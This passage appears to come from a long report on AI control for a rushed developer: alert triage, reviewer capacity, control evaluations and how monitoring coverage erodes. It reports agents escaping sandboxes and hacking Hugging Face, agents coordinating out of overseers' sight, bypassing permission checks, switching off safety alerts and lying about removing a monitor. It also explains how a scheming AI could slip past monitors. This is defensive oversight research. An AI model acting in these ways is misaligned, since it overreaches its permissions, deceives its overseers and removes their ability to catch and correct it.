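Anthropic sends its reviewers far fewer cases. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report, describes a second automated stage that filters out false alarms. It leaves about 50 trajectories (records of agents' runs) a week for researchers who specialise in control. At two hours each, that is work for three or four people. A company can therefore use filtering to fit the workload to the staff it has, but reviewing the 50 remaining cases can't establish whether the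 filter discards anything important.

### Why nearly every alert is false

The rarer harmful records are (the lower their base rate), the more false alarms reviewers must go through to find one. Suppose one record in a million is harmful, so that the agents produce three harmful records a day. Even if the monitor catches all three, they are among 3,000 alerts. If it catches 80% of harmful records, on average one alert in 1,250 is real.

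A base rate of one in a million is realistic for some kinds of bad behaviour. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings about its model Claude Mythos Preview, reports that monitoring found clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than 0.0002% of completions, or two in a million. Attempts to get round restrictions were more common but appeared in fewer than 0.01%. These figures count only the cases that monitoring caught, so the true rates could be higher.

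A reviewer who examines 24 cases a day would see a real one about once every 52 working days, and would have roughly a two-in-three chance of seeing none during a four-week effort.

Low base rates also mean that an understaffed developer should reduce false alarms before trying to raise the monitor's detection rate. When people can read only 8% of the alerts, raising the detection rate from 80% to 100% helps them find one more harmful record about every three weeks. Cutting false alarms by 90% while keeping the detection rate at 80% leaves 300 alerts a day. The team can read 240 of those, so it finds ten times as many harmful records as before.

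The search that followed Anthropic's incidents shows how large the review workload can get. After finding a fourth incident in August, the company scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged and found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. At 15 minutes per transcript, ten human reviewers would have needed about 150 years to review them.

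Planning around a low base rate is risky because scheming may not occur at a steady rate. Copies of a scheming model could behave well for months and then act together. The average rate over those months would look tiny, and by the time the copies acted, reviewers would have learned to expect alerts to be false alarms.

### Five ways to cope with too many alerts

A team that can't examine every alert must decide which ones to leave unread. Working through them in order of arrival and dropping none is worse than almost any other rule, because after five days the team has a backlog of 13,800 cases and a new alert waits more than 57 working days.

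The table works through the available choices for the ten-person team. It keeps the 80% detection rate, with the optimistic assumption that reviewers recognise every harmful record they examine. The figures in the second column are also invented.

| Choice | Added assumption | Harmful records that people find | Speed, and what the team gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick alerts at random | None | 6.4% | Same day for 8% of alerts; nobody reads the rest |
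| Raise the threshold | Flagging only 240 records a day cuts the detection rate to 50% | 50% | Same day; fainter signs of trouble never reach anyone |
| Sample | The monitor reads a random 8% of records | 6.4% | Same day; most activity goes unread, but the monitor needs less compute |
| Rank by severity | 300 alerts a day concern critical systems | 64% on those systems, none elsewhere | Same day for the worst cases; slow sabotage may look minor |
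| Let AI close cases | AI closes 95% of alerts, including 10% of the real ones | 72% | Minutes for most cases; the team has to trust the AI |
| Slow the agents | The company cuts their work to 8% | 80% | Same day; the company loses 92% of the agents' work |

Raising the threshold works well here only because harmful records tend to look more suspicious than innocent ones. That assumption is reasonable for clumsy misbehaviour, but a capable schemer would try to make its actions look ordinary. If it succeeded, a higher threshold would mostly remove the alerts on harmful records.

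Sampling is no better than chance at finding harmful records, but an agent can't predict which of its records the monitor will read, and the sample gives the team a representative picture of ordinary activity. It works better against long schemes than against single acts. Anthropic sampled some of its internal traffic at a rate of 0.2%, and both ai.rud.is and Diario TI (2026) report that the cybersecurity incidents occurred in that traffic. At that rate, the monitor has a 1 in 500 chance of reading any one harmful record. If an episode leaves 100 records, the chance that the monitor reads at least one is 18%, and with 1,000 records it is 86%.

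Ranking alerts by severity suits a team whose main concern is takeover. Alerts about training code, model weights or the systems that assign computing jobs go to the top, while an alert about an agent deleting the wrong test file can wait. This ranking works poorly for catching sabotaged safety research, because a single poor experiment would never rank high.

Slowing the agents gives the most protection but removes most of the reason to use them. A rushed developer might still do it for a few dangerous tasks. When Anthropic restarted most of its reinforcement learning after its summer pause, it kept some high-risk training environments closed until people could review them manually. A rushed developer could not do the same for 30,000 agents.

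That leaves AI as the most useful reviewer for a small team, even though it makes mistakes. In the table's example, it closes 2,850 cases a day and passes 150 to people, who need about 38 hours to review them. The AI wrongly closes a tenth of the harmful cases, but people still find more than ten times as many as they would by picking cases at random. Running the AI probably costs little compared with monitoring millions of records.

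Anthropic used AI in this way after discovering that filters against biological weapons had been off for 11 months on the platforms where contractors rate its models. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), reports that Claude Sonnet 5 went through the roughly 133 million conversations from that period. It picked out 1,197 suspicious transcripts, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 62 were read closely. Anthropic found no evidence of malicious use. Ten people could examine all 1,197 in a week at 15 minutes each. But the AI was searching for human misuse, so it had no obvious reason to hide anything.

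An AI monitor may make mistakes related to those of the AI it reviews, even if the two aren't colluding. Anthropic found that its new offline monitors would have missed the most serious of the four incidents because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that no real harm was occurring.

Rechecking a random sample of the cases the AI closes does little to show whether it is closing harmful ones. In the example, the team can recheck 90 closed cases a day, or 1,800 over four weeks, but so few of the closed cases are harmful that it would probably not find even one. The team learns more by adding fake harmful cases, as in untrusted monitoring, and counting how many the AI closes, though a scheming AI might recognise them.

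A team of ten could sensibly combine several of these choices. It could let AI close routine cases, have people look at every alert about critical systems, and use fake cases to test both the AI and the reviewers. The team would still examine very little of everything else.

### What happens to reviewers under load

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company through such an increase in work. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to code that a colleague can review before it takes effect. The study uses records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

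By April 2026 the average active developer was producing 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 before the target. More people were also contributing, so total volume grew by a factor of 3.1. The number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | About 39% | About 21% |
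| Pull requests with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The company handled the extra pull requests by reviewing a smaller share of them carefully, as people did not become faster at careful review. The share that received a written comment fell from 39% to 21% while volume tripled, so the number with a comment grew to about 1.7 times its earlier level, close to the growth in reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The number of changes that no colleague reviewed rose about ninefold.

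Code quality did not fall on the study's measures. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that these measures miss many defects and long-term costs. The measures are even less useful for detecting sabotage, since a saboteur would choose changes that nobody saw a need to undo.

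The company isn't a frontier developer, and nobody there was looking for hostile AI. Near the end of the study, it also revised its rules to let some changes through with AI review and automatic approval, so the fall in human review was partly the company's choice. This makes the fall more relevant to a rushed developer, whose managers would face the same choice with less time to think about it.

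*On Autopilot?* (2026) found a similar pattern in open-source software, where project members closed most AI-assisted pull requests without explicit review. Contributors with little stake in the code also got AI-assisted changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did, while the reverse was true for changes made without AI. If a company's reviewers behaved this way, they would review the least trustworthy changes least carefully.

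It is less clear how much longer AI-written code takes to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code. He et al. found no difference in the number of rounds, but AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge. An estimator could add 10% to 20% to the time per case as a precaution, although neither study covered security alerts.

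People who have dismissed a long run of false alarms examine the next alert less carefully, an effect security teams call alert fatigue. The silent approvals at He and colleagues' company look similar, though the reviewers may have just trusted the earlier AI review. He and colleagues also cite warnings from older automation research that people come to rely too heavily on a system once they can't keep up with supervising it.

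Reading faster does not make up for having too few reviewers. Suppose a reviewer who spends 15 minutes on each alert recognises 90% of harmful cases, and one who spends five minutes recognises 30%. The faster team reviews 24% of alerts instead of 8%, but either way it catches 7.2% of the flagged harmful cases. The number of alerts reviewed each day triples, which would look like progress in a report to management.

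The fake cases that test an AI reviewer can test people too. If each of the ten reviewers receives one a day, the team uses about 4% of its capacity on them and has 200 results after four weeks. That is enough to show whether reviewers miss a tenth of the fakes or half of them, and whether they get worse over time. The fakes also give reviewers a reason to keep looking, since otherwise they might wait months for a real case.

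### How long alerts wait for a person

The fastest well-documented response in 2026 came from OpenAI. In September, a model in training reached the live internet. Business Today reports that OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the training run was still under way. A company can evidently have a person review an alert within minutes if it gives the activity high enough priority.

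According to Diario TI, OpenAI's alerts outside frontier training reach people only during working hours, and alerts for internal use of its coding agent Codex are switched off. Diario TI also lists false alarms among the limitations OpenAI acknowledges. So even a company with far more staff than the rushed developer's ten has had to ration its reviewers' attention.

A 40-hour working week covers less than a quarter of the hours in which agents run. An alert raised at 6 p.m. on Friday would go unread for 63 hours if staff returned at 9 a.m. on Monday. OpenAI replayed the activity that led to the Hugging Face attack through its expanded monitoring, which raised an alert more than 30 hours before the agents had broken in. That is a long warning, although OpenAI built the new system knowing what the attack looked like. If the alert had gone to a team that was away for the weekend, the agents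 would have broken in before anyone read it.

Round-the-clock cover is hard for a small team. Keeping one reviewer at work at all times takes 28 six-hour shifts a week, or nearly six people working five shifts each. A team of ten would have four people left for everything else. The team could instead have people on call at home for the few alerts that can't wait, such as an unauthorised transfer of model weights.

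In its October review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR noted that the company's human review lagged by days, Diario TI reports. METR also concluded that the risk was low mainly because the models had limited abilities, and less because of the safeguards. The lag will therefore matter more as the models improve.

Some problems took much longer to come to light. On 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. On a Philadelphia police page, it used a form to submit a false tip about an unsolved murder. The model's instructions had ruled out several kinds of action but had not mentioned forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*.

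Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model submitted it, and told the police on 7 October. The police system had marked it as spam, so it never reached an investigator. Anthropic then ended the automated process and added a further check for future tests, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. The harm was slight and there is no sign of scheming, but Anthropic took more than ten weeks to notice an action that was visible to an outside organisation.

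The break-ins during cybersecurity tests took even longer to find. The earliest of the first three dated from April, but Anthropic did not begin the review that uncovered them until 23 July. It then acted quickly, stopping all of its cyber evaluations that same day. The fourth incident happened in January but was not found until August, because the first search had missed a set of transcripts.

More reviewers would have done little to shorten those delays, because the tests ran without much of Anthropic's usual monitoring and so would have produced few alerts to read, if any. People can also overlook behaviour that an agent makes no attempt to hide. In a separate case, described in a report that Webull carried, Claude agents refused parts of their task, and the people running them did not notice until a manual review three days later.

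OpenAI's 18-minute response time describes one closely watched activity, so it can't be applied to a whole company. For agents doing ordinary work at a developer with ten safety staff, a delay of several days is a more reasonable assumption. Without alerts, the delay may last until somebody happens to look.

### Whether human understanding will be the bottleneck

More staff would shorten the queue of alerts, but reviewers might still struggle to understand what the AIs have done. The AI 2040 alignment roadmap predicts that at a company whose AIs can already automate AI research, limits on human understanding will eventually hold back safety research more than limits on the AIs' abilities. It argues that such a company would gain little from building still more capable AIs before handoff, because it would have to restrain them until people understood each piece of work well enough to be sure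 it was right.

The argument depends on the AIs being untrusted. If they might be scheming, the company can't build on a result until people have checked it, so human review limits the pace of research. Suppose an AI takes one day to produce a result, people take two days to understand it, and the next result builds on it. Each cycle takes three days. Making the AI ten times as fast would cut the cycle to 2.1 days. Halving the time people need instead would cut it to two days, a slightly bigger gain.

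Experience at He and colleagues' company supports part of this. They conclude that human attention and judgement become the bottleneck once AI makes code easy to write, and careful review at their company barely grew faster than the number of reviewers. But those engineers were reading ordinary software in a field they knew. Work by AIs that are inventing new methods would be harder to follow, so the roadmap's bottleneck could be tighter than theirs, though this is still a forecast.

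AI can review the work too. It can read everything, explain it, and direct people to the passages that need judgement. Developers already rely on this help. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey of developers in which only 1% had no experience of AI review, and 79% used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review.

The same survey gives little support to the idea that AI review solves the problem of volume. Its figures are correlations and don't establish causation, and the accompanying interviews suggest that people turn to AI review because they already have too much to read. AI review also creates work, since 89% of respondents checked whether AI comments on the pull requests they reviewed were valid. But only 13% used AI to decide which pull requests deserved their attention. An overloaded alert team needs that kind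 of help most, so the most useful form of AI review may still be largely untried.

AI reviewers can take over more work from people when a person can easily check their answers. If an AI reports that nobody requested a computing job, a person can confirm this from the records in a minute, even if the AI is far more capable than they are. But if the AI reports that a new alignment method will still work on the next model, there may be no record to check. The person then has to follow the AI's reasoning, and a misaligned AI could write a persuasive explanation for a bad method.

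AI is therefore likely to help a lot with the 3,000 alerts, but much less with the safety research that a handoff would depend on. Breaking large claims into small steps that people can check would make AI more useful for that research, but each result would take longer. The only other option is to accept the AI's verdict without understanding it, which amounts to the unplanned handoff that the roadmap predicts at most companies.

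## Testing the measures in a few weeks

The detection rates and response times in the staffing examples were assumptions. A developer can replace them with measurements by running a control evaluation, a test in which a red team plays a scheming AI and tries to get something harmful past the safeguards. A rushed developer has perhaps three weeks for this, and outside specialists have needed that long just to look for gaps in one company's monitoring.

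### What a control evaluation has to establish

The evaluation should measure how often a determined attempt gets through the whole chain of safeguards. An attempt fails only if a monitor reads the action and flags it, and somebody then stops it before it does harm. A company that tests only the monitor can therefore make its safeguards look much better than they are. In the staffing example, ten reviewers could examine 8% of the day's alerts. Even if the monitor flagged 95% of the red team's actions, reviewers would see fewer than 8% of those actions. The red team's alerts need to reach reviewers unannounced, mixed in with the real ones.

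The monitor also has to run at the threshold the company intends to use. A monitor that flags everything will catch every attempt, so a catch rate means little unless the company also records how many harmless actions the monitor flagged.

A good brief for a tester leaves the method open but names one harm, so there is little room to argue afterwards about what counts as success. When METR's David Rein tested Anthropic's safeguards in early 2026, his task was to imagine that he was an evil Claude and work out how to launch a rogue deployment without getting caught, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*.

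A company that shortens the evaluation still gets a catch rate that looks the same as one from a thorough evaluation. But the testers will have covered fewer harms and tried only their first ideas, and they may have reported gaps that nobody had time to fix and retest.

### Six stages in fifteen working days

The table gives one possible schedule for three weeks. The durations are guesses.

| Stage | Days | Has to wait for | Can run at the same time |
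|---|---|---|---|
| Agree on the harms | 1 | Nothing | Giving the red team access to code and documents |
| Build realistic tasks | 3 | The list of harms | The red team's study of the safeguards |
| Red team | 6 | The first finished task | Building more tasks |
| Repair | 2 | A gap to repair | Attempts on parts that the repair doesn't touch |
| Retest | 2 | The repair | Drafting the report |
| Report | 1 | The retest | Nothing |

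Agreeing on the harms means deciding in advance what the red team must achieve, such as keeping an unrecorded copy of an agent running for an hour. The tasks should use the same tools and kind of code as the company's real work, because a monitor may do better on artificial tasks.

The tasks also have to be safe to run. If the company uses a real model as the attacker, it needs an isolated environment and harmless stand-ins for things like model weights. A company that rushes this step could cause the kind of harm it is trying to prevent, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in their hacking tests.

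More staff can shorten the building and repair stages, but retesting has to wait until the repairs are made. The red team also needs the safeguards to stay fixed while it attacks them, or it won't know which version an attempt defeated. When METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring in the summer of 2026, OpenAI was expanding the system, so they assessed it as it had stood on and before their first day.

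### How much a clean result can prove

Suppose the red team makes *n* attempts and the safeguards stop every one. The true miss rate may still be above zero, because the testers may just have been unlucky. The usual way to express this is to find the miss rate *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time. If the attempts are independent:

**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05**

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p* when *p* is small, so the 95% upper bound on the miss rate, *p*, is about 3/*n*.

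Four testers who each make one serious attempt a day will make 60 attempts in 15 working days. If all 60 fail, the bound is 5%. A bound of 1% needs 300 attempts, which would take the same four people 15 weeks.

| Attempts, all stopped | Time for four testers | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 week | About 15% |
| 60 | 3 weeks | 5% |
| 100 | 5 weeks | 3% |
| 300 | 15 weeks | 1% |

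One miss among the 60 attempts raises the bound to about 8%, and three misses raise it to about 12%.

If the measures miss 5% of attempts, a scheming AI has at most a 5% chance of success when the company shuts the agents down after the first attempt it catches. If the company only blocks the attempts it catches, an AI that tries 20 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

The rushed developer won't reach 60 attempts anyway, because they would take up all 15 days. The schedule above has six days of red-teaming, which gives 24 attempts and a bound of about 12%. If the team finds a gap, the company then changes the safeguards, and the earlier attempts were on a system that no longer exists. Two days of retesting provide eight attempts on the new one. Even if all eight fail, the miss rate could be as high as 31%. (The 3/*n* shortcut gives 37.5%, which is too high because the approximation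 is poor for so few attempts.)

Engineers can also rerun the recordings of earlier attempts in a few hours to check whether the repair has broken anything that used to work. The rerun adds little to the bound, because recorded attacks can't adapt to the repair.

The test also takes up a lot of the team's time. In the budget example, the team of ten had 100 person-days left after building and connecting their monitor. Four testers would use 60 of those in three weeks, and someone still has to read the real alerts.

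### Similar attempts and weak red teams

The 3/*n* rule assumes independent attempts, but a tester may spend days trying variations on one idea, and colleagues who have read the same documents tend to think of the same things. Suppose a team makes 60 attempts, five on each of 12 ideas. If attempts that share an idea always succeed or fail together, the team has effectively made only 12 attempts, and the bound is about 22% rather than 5%.

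If attempts at the same idea only tend to succeed or fail together, the bound is somewhere in between. Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several members of one household, and they divide the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the group size and *r* is the correlation within each group. With five attempts per idea and a correlation of 0.5, the 60 attempts count as 20 independent ones, and the bound is about 14%.

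A monitor's performance can also depend heavily on one detail that all the attempts share. Diario TI reports that METR found a monitor flagged either about 50% or about 1% of the actions in one incident with an Anthropic model, depending on which parts of the record it could read. A red team that tested the monitor only with the more favorable access would miss the 1% rate.

A scheming AI wouldn't choose its strategies at random either. Suppose the safeguards always stop nine of ten strategies but stop the tenth only half the time. If a red team chose evenly among the ten, the safeguards would miss 5% of its attempts on average, so they could still stop 60 in a row. An AI that knew which strategy to use would succeed half the time.

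A weak red team makes the safeguards look strong because it misses the tenth strategy. Outside testers found gaps at both companies whose monitoring they attacked in 2026, so a rushed developer should expect its own system to have some. Suppose it puts the chance of a serious gap at 90%, and that a strong red team would find such a gap 95% of the time but a weak one only 30%. The chance that a serious gap exists falls to about 31% after a strong team finds nothing, but only to 86% after a weak team does, even though the two teams' reports could be identical.

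A company can test how well its red team finds gaps by having engineers weaken a test copy of the safeguards in ten ways and counting how many the team finds. If the team finds only three, it has probably missed most of the real gaps too, unless the planted ones were unusually hard to find.

AI agents could make thousands of attempts, and if the measures caught 3,000 out of 3,000, the upper bound on the miss rate would fall to 0.1%. But the agents that METR tested in early 2026 were poor at stealth and at anticipating an adversary, so most of their attempts would probably repeat a few clumsy ideas. It makes more sense for people to invent the strategies and for agents to carry out each one a few hundred times. This would give the company an accurate miss rate for each strategy tested, but no information about strategies it hadn't thought of.

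### How long outside testers have taken

Rein worked alone inside Anthropic for three weeks, and METR published the result on 26 March 2026, according to METR's *Updates*. He attacked only a subset of the company's monitoring and security systems. Anthropic gave him substantial access to the relevant systems and made staff available for questions throughout, according to a summary titled *Red teaming Anthropic's internal agent monitoring systems*. He found several gaps, some of which Anthropic had repaired by the time METR published. METR did not think any of the gaps severely undermined the company's main claims.

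The exercise at OpenAI ran from 21 July to 11 August 2026, with one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research. They had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They worked on OpenAI's premises, with an escort and on computers that never left the building. They also found gaps, and OpenAI says it has since fixed all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this when they published.

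OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary on 22 October, 72 days after the exercise ended. OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information, and the testers could not disclose on their own what it had removed. A rushed developer could get private findings from an outside test in time to act on them, but its next model would probably be in use before anyone else read about them.

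METR published its assessment of four companies, which drew on Rein's test, on 19 May, about three months after the start of the period it examined. METR says the breadth of its analysis and the depth of its access let it draw a conclusion about risk without the caveats its earlier projects needed. But the period it examined had ended two months before publication.

Reviewing a company's own evidence also takes time. METR (2026) took about a month to review an unredacted version of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible, but said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. A company testing a model before its first use has no such evidence.

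The shortest of these projects was an investigation of one incident. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report spending six days in total at OpenAI trying to understand what its agents had done in the Hugging Face attack. They focused on one week of July.

OpenAI agreed to some longer projects in November 2026. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes a team of six from Apollo Research that will work inside the company for four months. The team will examine whether training encouraged models to subvert their developer, whether red-teaming can bring out such behaviour, whether it has already happened in internal use, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Transluce, another of the four outside groups, has six weeks to assess the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment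 tests.

| Exercise | Time | Testers | Person-weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | 3 weeks | 1 | 3 |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | 3 weeks | 2 | 6 |
| Wijk and colleagues at OpenAI | 6 days | 3 | Up to 3.6 |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, planned | 4 months | 6 | About 100 |
| The rushed developer's own red team | 3 weeks | 4 | 12 |

The rushed developer's four testers would have more working time than either three-week exercise had, and access that outsiders have struggled to get. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of OpenAI's four new assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. She values interviews because staff can tell testers what the testers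 are missing. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

Testers who are employees can ask a colleague how people really use a system. But in a team of ten, they may well have built the safeguards they are attacking, and they will tend to overlook the same problems in testing that they overlooked when building. The company could reduce this problem by borrowing even one experienced attacker from outside for the six days of red-teaming.

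### The Hugging Face incident and its replay

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised parts of both OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to an internal research model, about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, that was running with reduced safeguards. The agents coordinated over several days through an unauthorised message board.

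They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained credentials, Diario TI reports, and later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data. The company had monitors for misaligned behaviour but was not running them on these tests. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

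OpenAI replayed this activity through its strengthened monitors, which triggered an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox, the isolated test environment, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Diario TI notes that this is OpenAI's own reconstruction and that no independent validation has been published.

The replay is worth having because a system that failed it would clearly not be ready. Passing it is much weaker evidence of readiness, partly because OpenAI already knew what the attack looked like. The recorded agents also had no misalignment monitor to evade, and a scheming AI that knew about the monitors might have acted differently.

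A single incident is also a very small sample. For one attempt and no misses, the formula gives an upper bound of 95% on the miss rate, so the replay alone hardly limits it. The sample is biased too, because a company can replay only the incidents it knows about, and it is more likely to know about the obvious ones.

The failure in July was that nobody had switched on the monitors for the tests in which the attack occurred. The replay assumes full coverage and measures how quickly the monitors would have raised the alarm. It doesn't show whether other activity is running unmonitored today. It also doesn't test the response, since nobody had to wake up, believe the alert and shut down an important experiment.

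In September the monitoring caught an escape within 15 minutes, which is better evidence because OpenAI had not staged the event or seen it before. But that is also one case, and it resembled the July incident, in which a model also reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The outside test by METR and Redwood covered the system before the expansion, so it doesn't show how well the expanded system works. OpenAI and METR had agreed in principle on a second, broader test of the monitors, but in November they were still discussing its scope.

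A developer with several recorded incidents could run a fairer replay by hiding some of them from the people who build the monitor. If the finished monitor caught all 20 of 20 hidden incidents, the upper bound on its miss rate would be about 14%, though only for incidents like those. The developer should also run the monitor with the same settings on a few days of ordinary activity and count the alerts, to check that it didn't catch the incidents by flagging nearly everything.

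### What to test first

With three weeks available, the cheapest checks should come first, because they can expose failures that would make the rest of the testing pointless.

1. **Coverage, in the first three days.** The team sends harmless marked actions through every route an agent can use, and counts how many the monitor reads. A script can send 300 in an afternoon, so a bound of 1% is within reach for the routes the team knows about. This check would have revealed the missing monitors in July if it had included OpenAI's hacking tests.
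2. **Response, throughout the three weeks.** Somebody raises a few false top-priority alerts without warning, including one on a Friday evening, and times how long it takes until a person with the authority to stop a job does so. Even five drills can reveal that nobody has that authority.
3. **One or two harms, with the best attackers available.** Rogue internal deployments and tampering with a successor model are good choices, since they matter most for takeover and a red team can attempt them within a day. Four people should spend their six days on as many different ideas as possible, and leave repetition to agents.
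4. **Repair and retest.** The company should reserve these four days at the start. If it runs out of time, testing one harm and confirming the repair is more useful than finding gaps in three and confirming none.
5. **Replays of known incidents.** These take a few hours, and the team should repeat them after every change.

Testing the measures against slow sabotage of safety research doesn't fit into this schedule. People may need to grade a thousand tasks to distinguish sabotage from ordinary poor work, so the final report should list this threat as untested.

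Readers of that report should be suspicious if the red team found nothing. One specialist working alone found several gaps at Anthropic in three weeks, so if a hurried team finds none, weak testers are a more likely explanation than perfect safeguards. A catch rate is almost useless without the number of attempts and the number of different ideas behind them, or if it counts alerts instead of actions that somebody stopped. It is also a bad sign if reviewers knew when the test would take place, or if the people who built the safeguards chose the attempts.

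Other warning signs appear after the test. The company may have announced repairs that nobody retested, or prevented the testers from saying what it removed from their report. It may also have changed the monitor or started using a more capable model. A red team's result for one model is weak evidence about its successor without a new round of attempts.

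## Keeping the measures in force while the company hurries

A red team tests the safeguards as they stand in one week. Afterwards the company keeps adding tools, moving code between projects and granting exceptions. Any of these changes can leave some agent activity unmonitored, even if the monitor works as well as it did in the test.

Suppose the monitor reads 99.9% of agent activity on the day of the test. Over the next three months activity triples, and half of the growth comes through a new tool that nobody has connected to the monitor. Coverage falls to 67%, even though nobody switched anything off. The monitor now reads twice as many records a day as before, so a team that counts only those records would think coverage had improved.

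### How coverage falls without anyone deciding to lower it

Monitoring coverage may have fallen in a similar way at OpenAI. In March 2026, the company said that less than 0.1% of its internal coding traffic went unmonitored, mostly in bespoke or local setups (Tarre 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*). METR later estimated that only 75% to 94% of the stronger models' traffic was eligible for monitoring. The two figures probably cover different sets of traffic, so the real fall may be smaller than it looks. But agent use was also growing fast. The median researcher went from modest use at the start of the year to daily use by mid-August (OpenAI 2026).

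"Eligible" also means only that the monitor is supposed to read the traffic. If a fault kept it from reading a tenth of the eligible traffic, true coverage would be 68% to 85%. The Straits Times reports that one of the gaps METR and Redwood Research found could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has since fixed that gap, and it has also extended monitoring to all internal use of Codex. A team of ten that has never measured its own coverage shouldn't assume that it exceeds 94%.

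Monitoring coverage at Anthropic depended on which tool an agent used, according to the company's August 2026 risk report, as set out by ai.rud.is. One monitor read all of the extended reasoning from common agent scaffolds, the software that connects a model to its tools. A second monitor, which also received the instructions, read 25% of the impactful actions from common coding scaffolds, 0.2% of other internal traffic that involved tools, and 0.02% of everything else, inconsistently. A new tool isn't common yet, so under a scheme like this it could easily start at one of the lowest rates and stay there until somebody reclassifies it.

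Exceptions granted to meet a deadline add up more slowly. Suppose staff get two a week, each covers a different 1% of agent activity, and nobody ends any of them. After ten weeks, 20% of the activity is exempt. If every exception lapsed after two weeks, about four would be open at any time, and the exempt share would stay near 4%.

An incident at Anthropic shows what can happen in such a gap, whatever caused it. The company was not logging or monitoring one employee's use of AI. That employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources, and old instructions led the agent to start helpers that bypassed the usual permission checks. Anthropic discovered the problem because one helper deleted many jobs. The company believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. It has since added blocking controls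 that would very likely have prevented the bypass. Its offline monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters.

### Eleven months without a filter

For eleven months, Anthropic's biological-weapons filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate its models, which is the company's longest known gap. It lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these filters, until April 2026, and about 50,000 people had access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The case shows how long a safeguard can be missing at a company that considers it essential, but it is not evidence about scheming, because these filters guard against misuse by people.

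According to ai.rud.is, the setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged, so there was nothing to review. Because the gap began on the first day, a graph of coverage over time would not have shown a drop.

An absence of alerts can be a sign that monitoring has failed. Anthropic's later AI search picked out 1,197 suspicious transcripts from the gap, or about 3.6 a day. Excluding the 757 that came from Anthropic's own teams still leaves more than one a day. If the filters would have flagged roughly the same conversations, a week without flags should have looked very odd. Noticing would have taken longer if the flags came in bunches, but it should hardly have taken eleven months.

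Besides ending the gap, Anthropic's remedy was that search, which could reveal past harm but came far too late to stop any.

Another fault in the company's hacking tests went unnoticed at first. Thezvi points out that models had unintended internet access 141,006 times in these tests, and that Anthropic noticed only after events at OpenAI prompted a large review of old records. He is replying to Anthropic's argument that its monitoring would reveal seriously misbehaving models, and the number is a strong reason to doubt that argument.

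### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened the company's monitoring while doing ordinary engineering. The fullest account is Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026). On 3 October, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol was building test tasks for a researcher, who had told it not to post anything in Slack. The agent eventually applied this instruction to automatic safety alerts too, and had them switched off. The monitor kept recording its findings, but no one was alerted.

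Three days later, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra removed the monitor from some code while copying a feature from another project. Another agent had told it never to disable the monitor. When the user asked whether it had removed the monitor, it said no.

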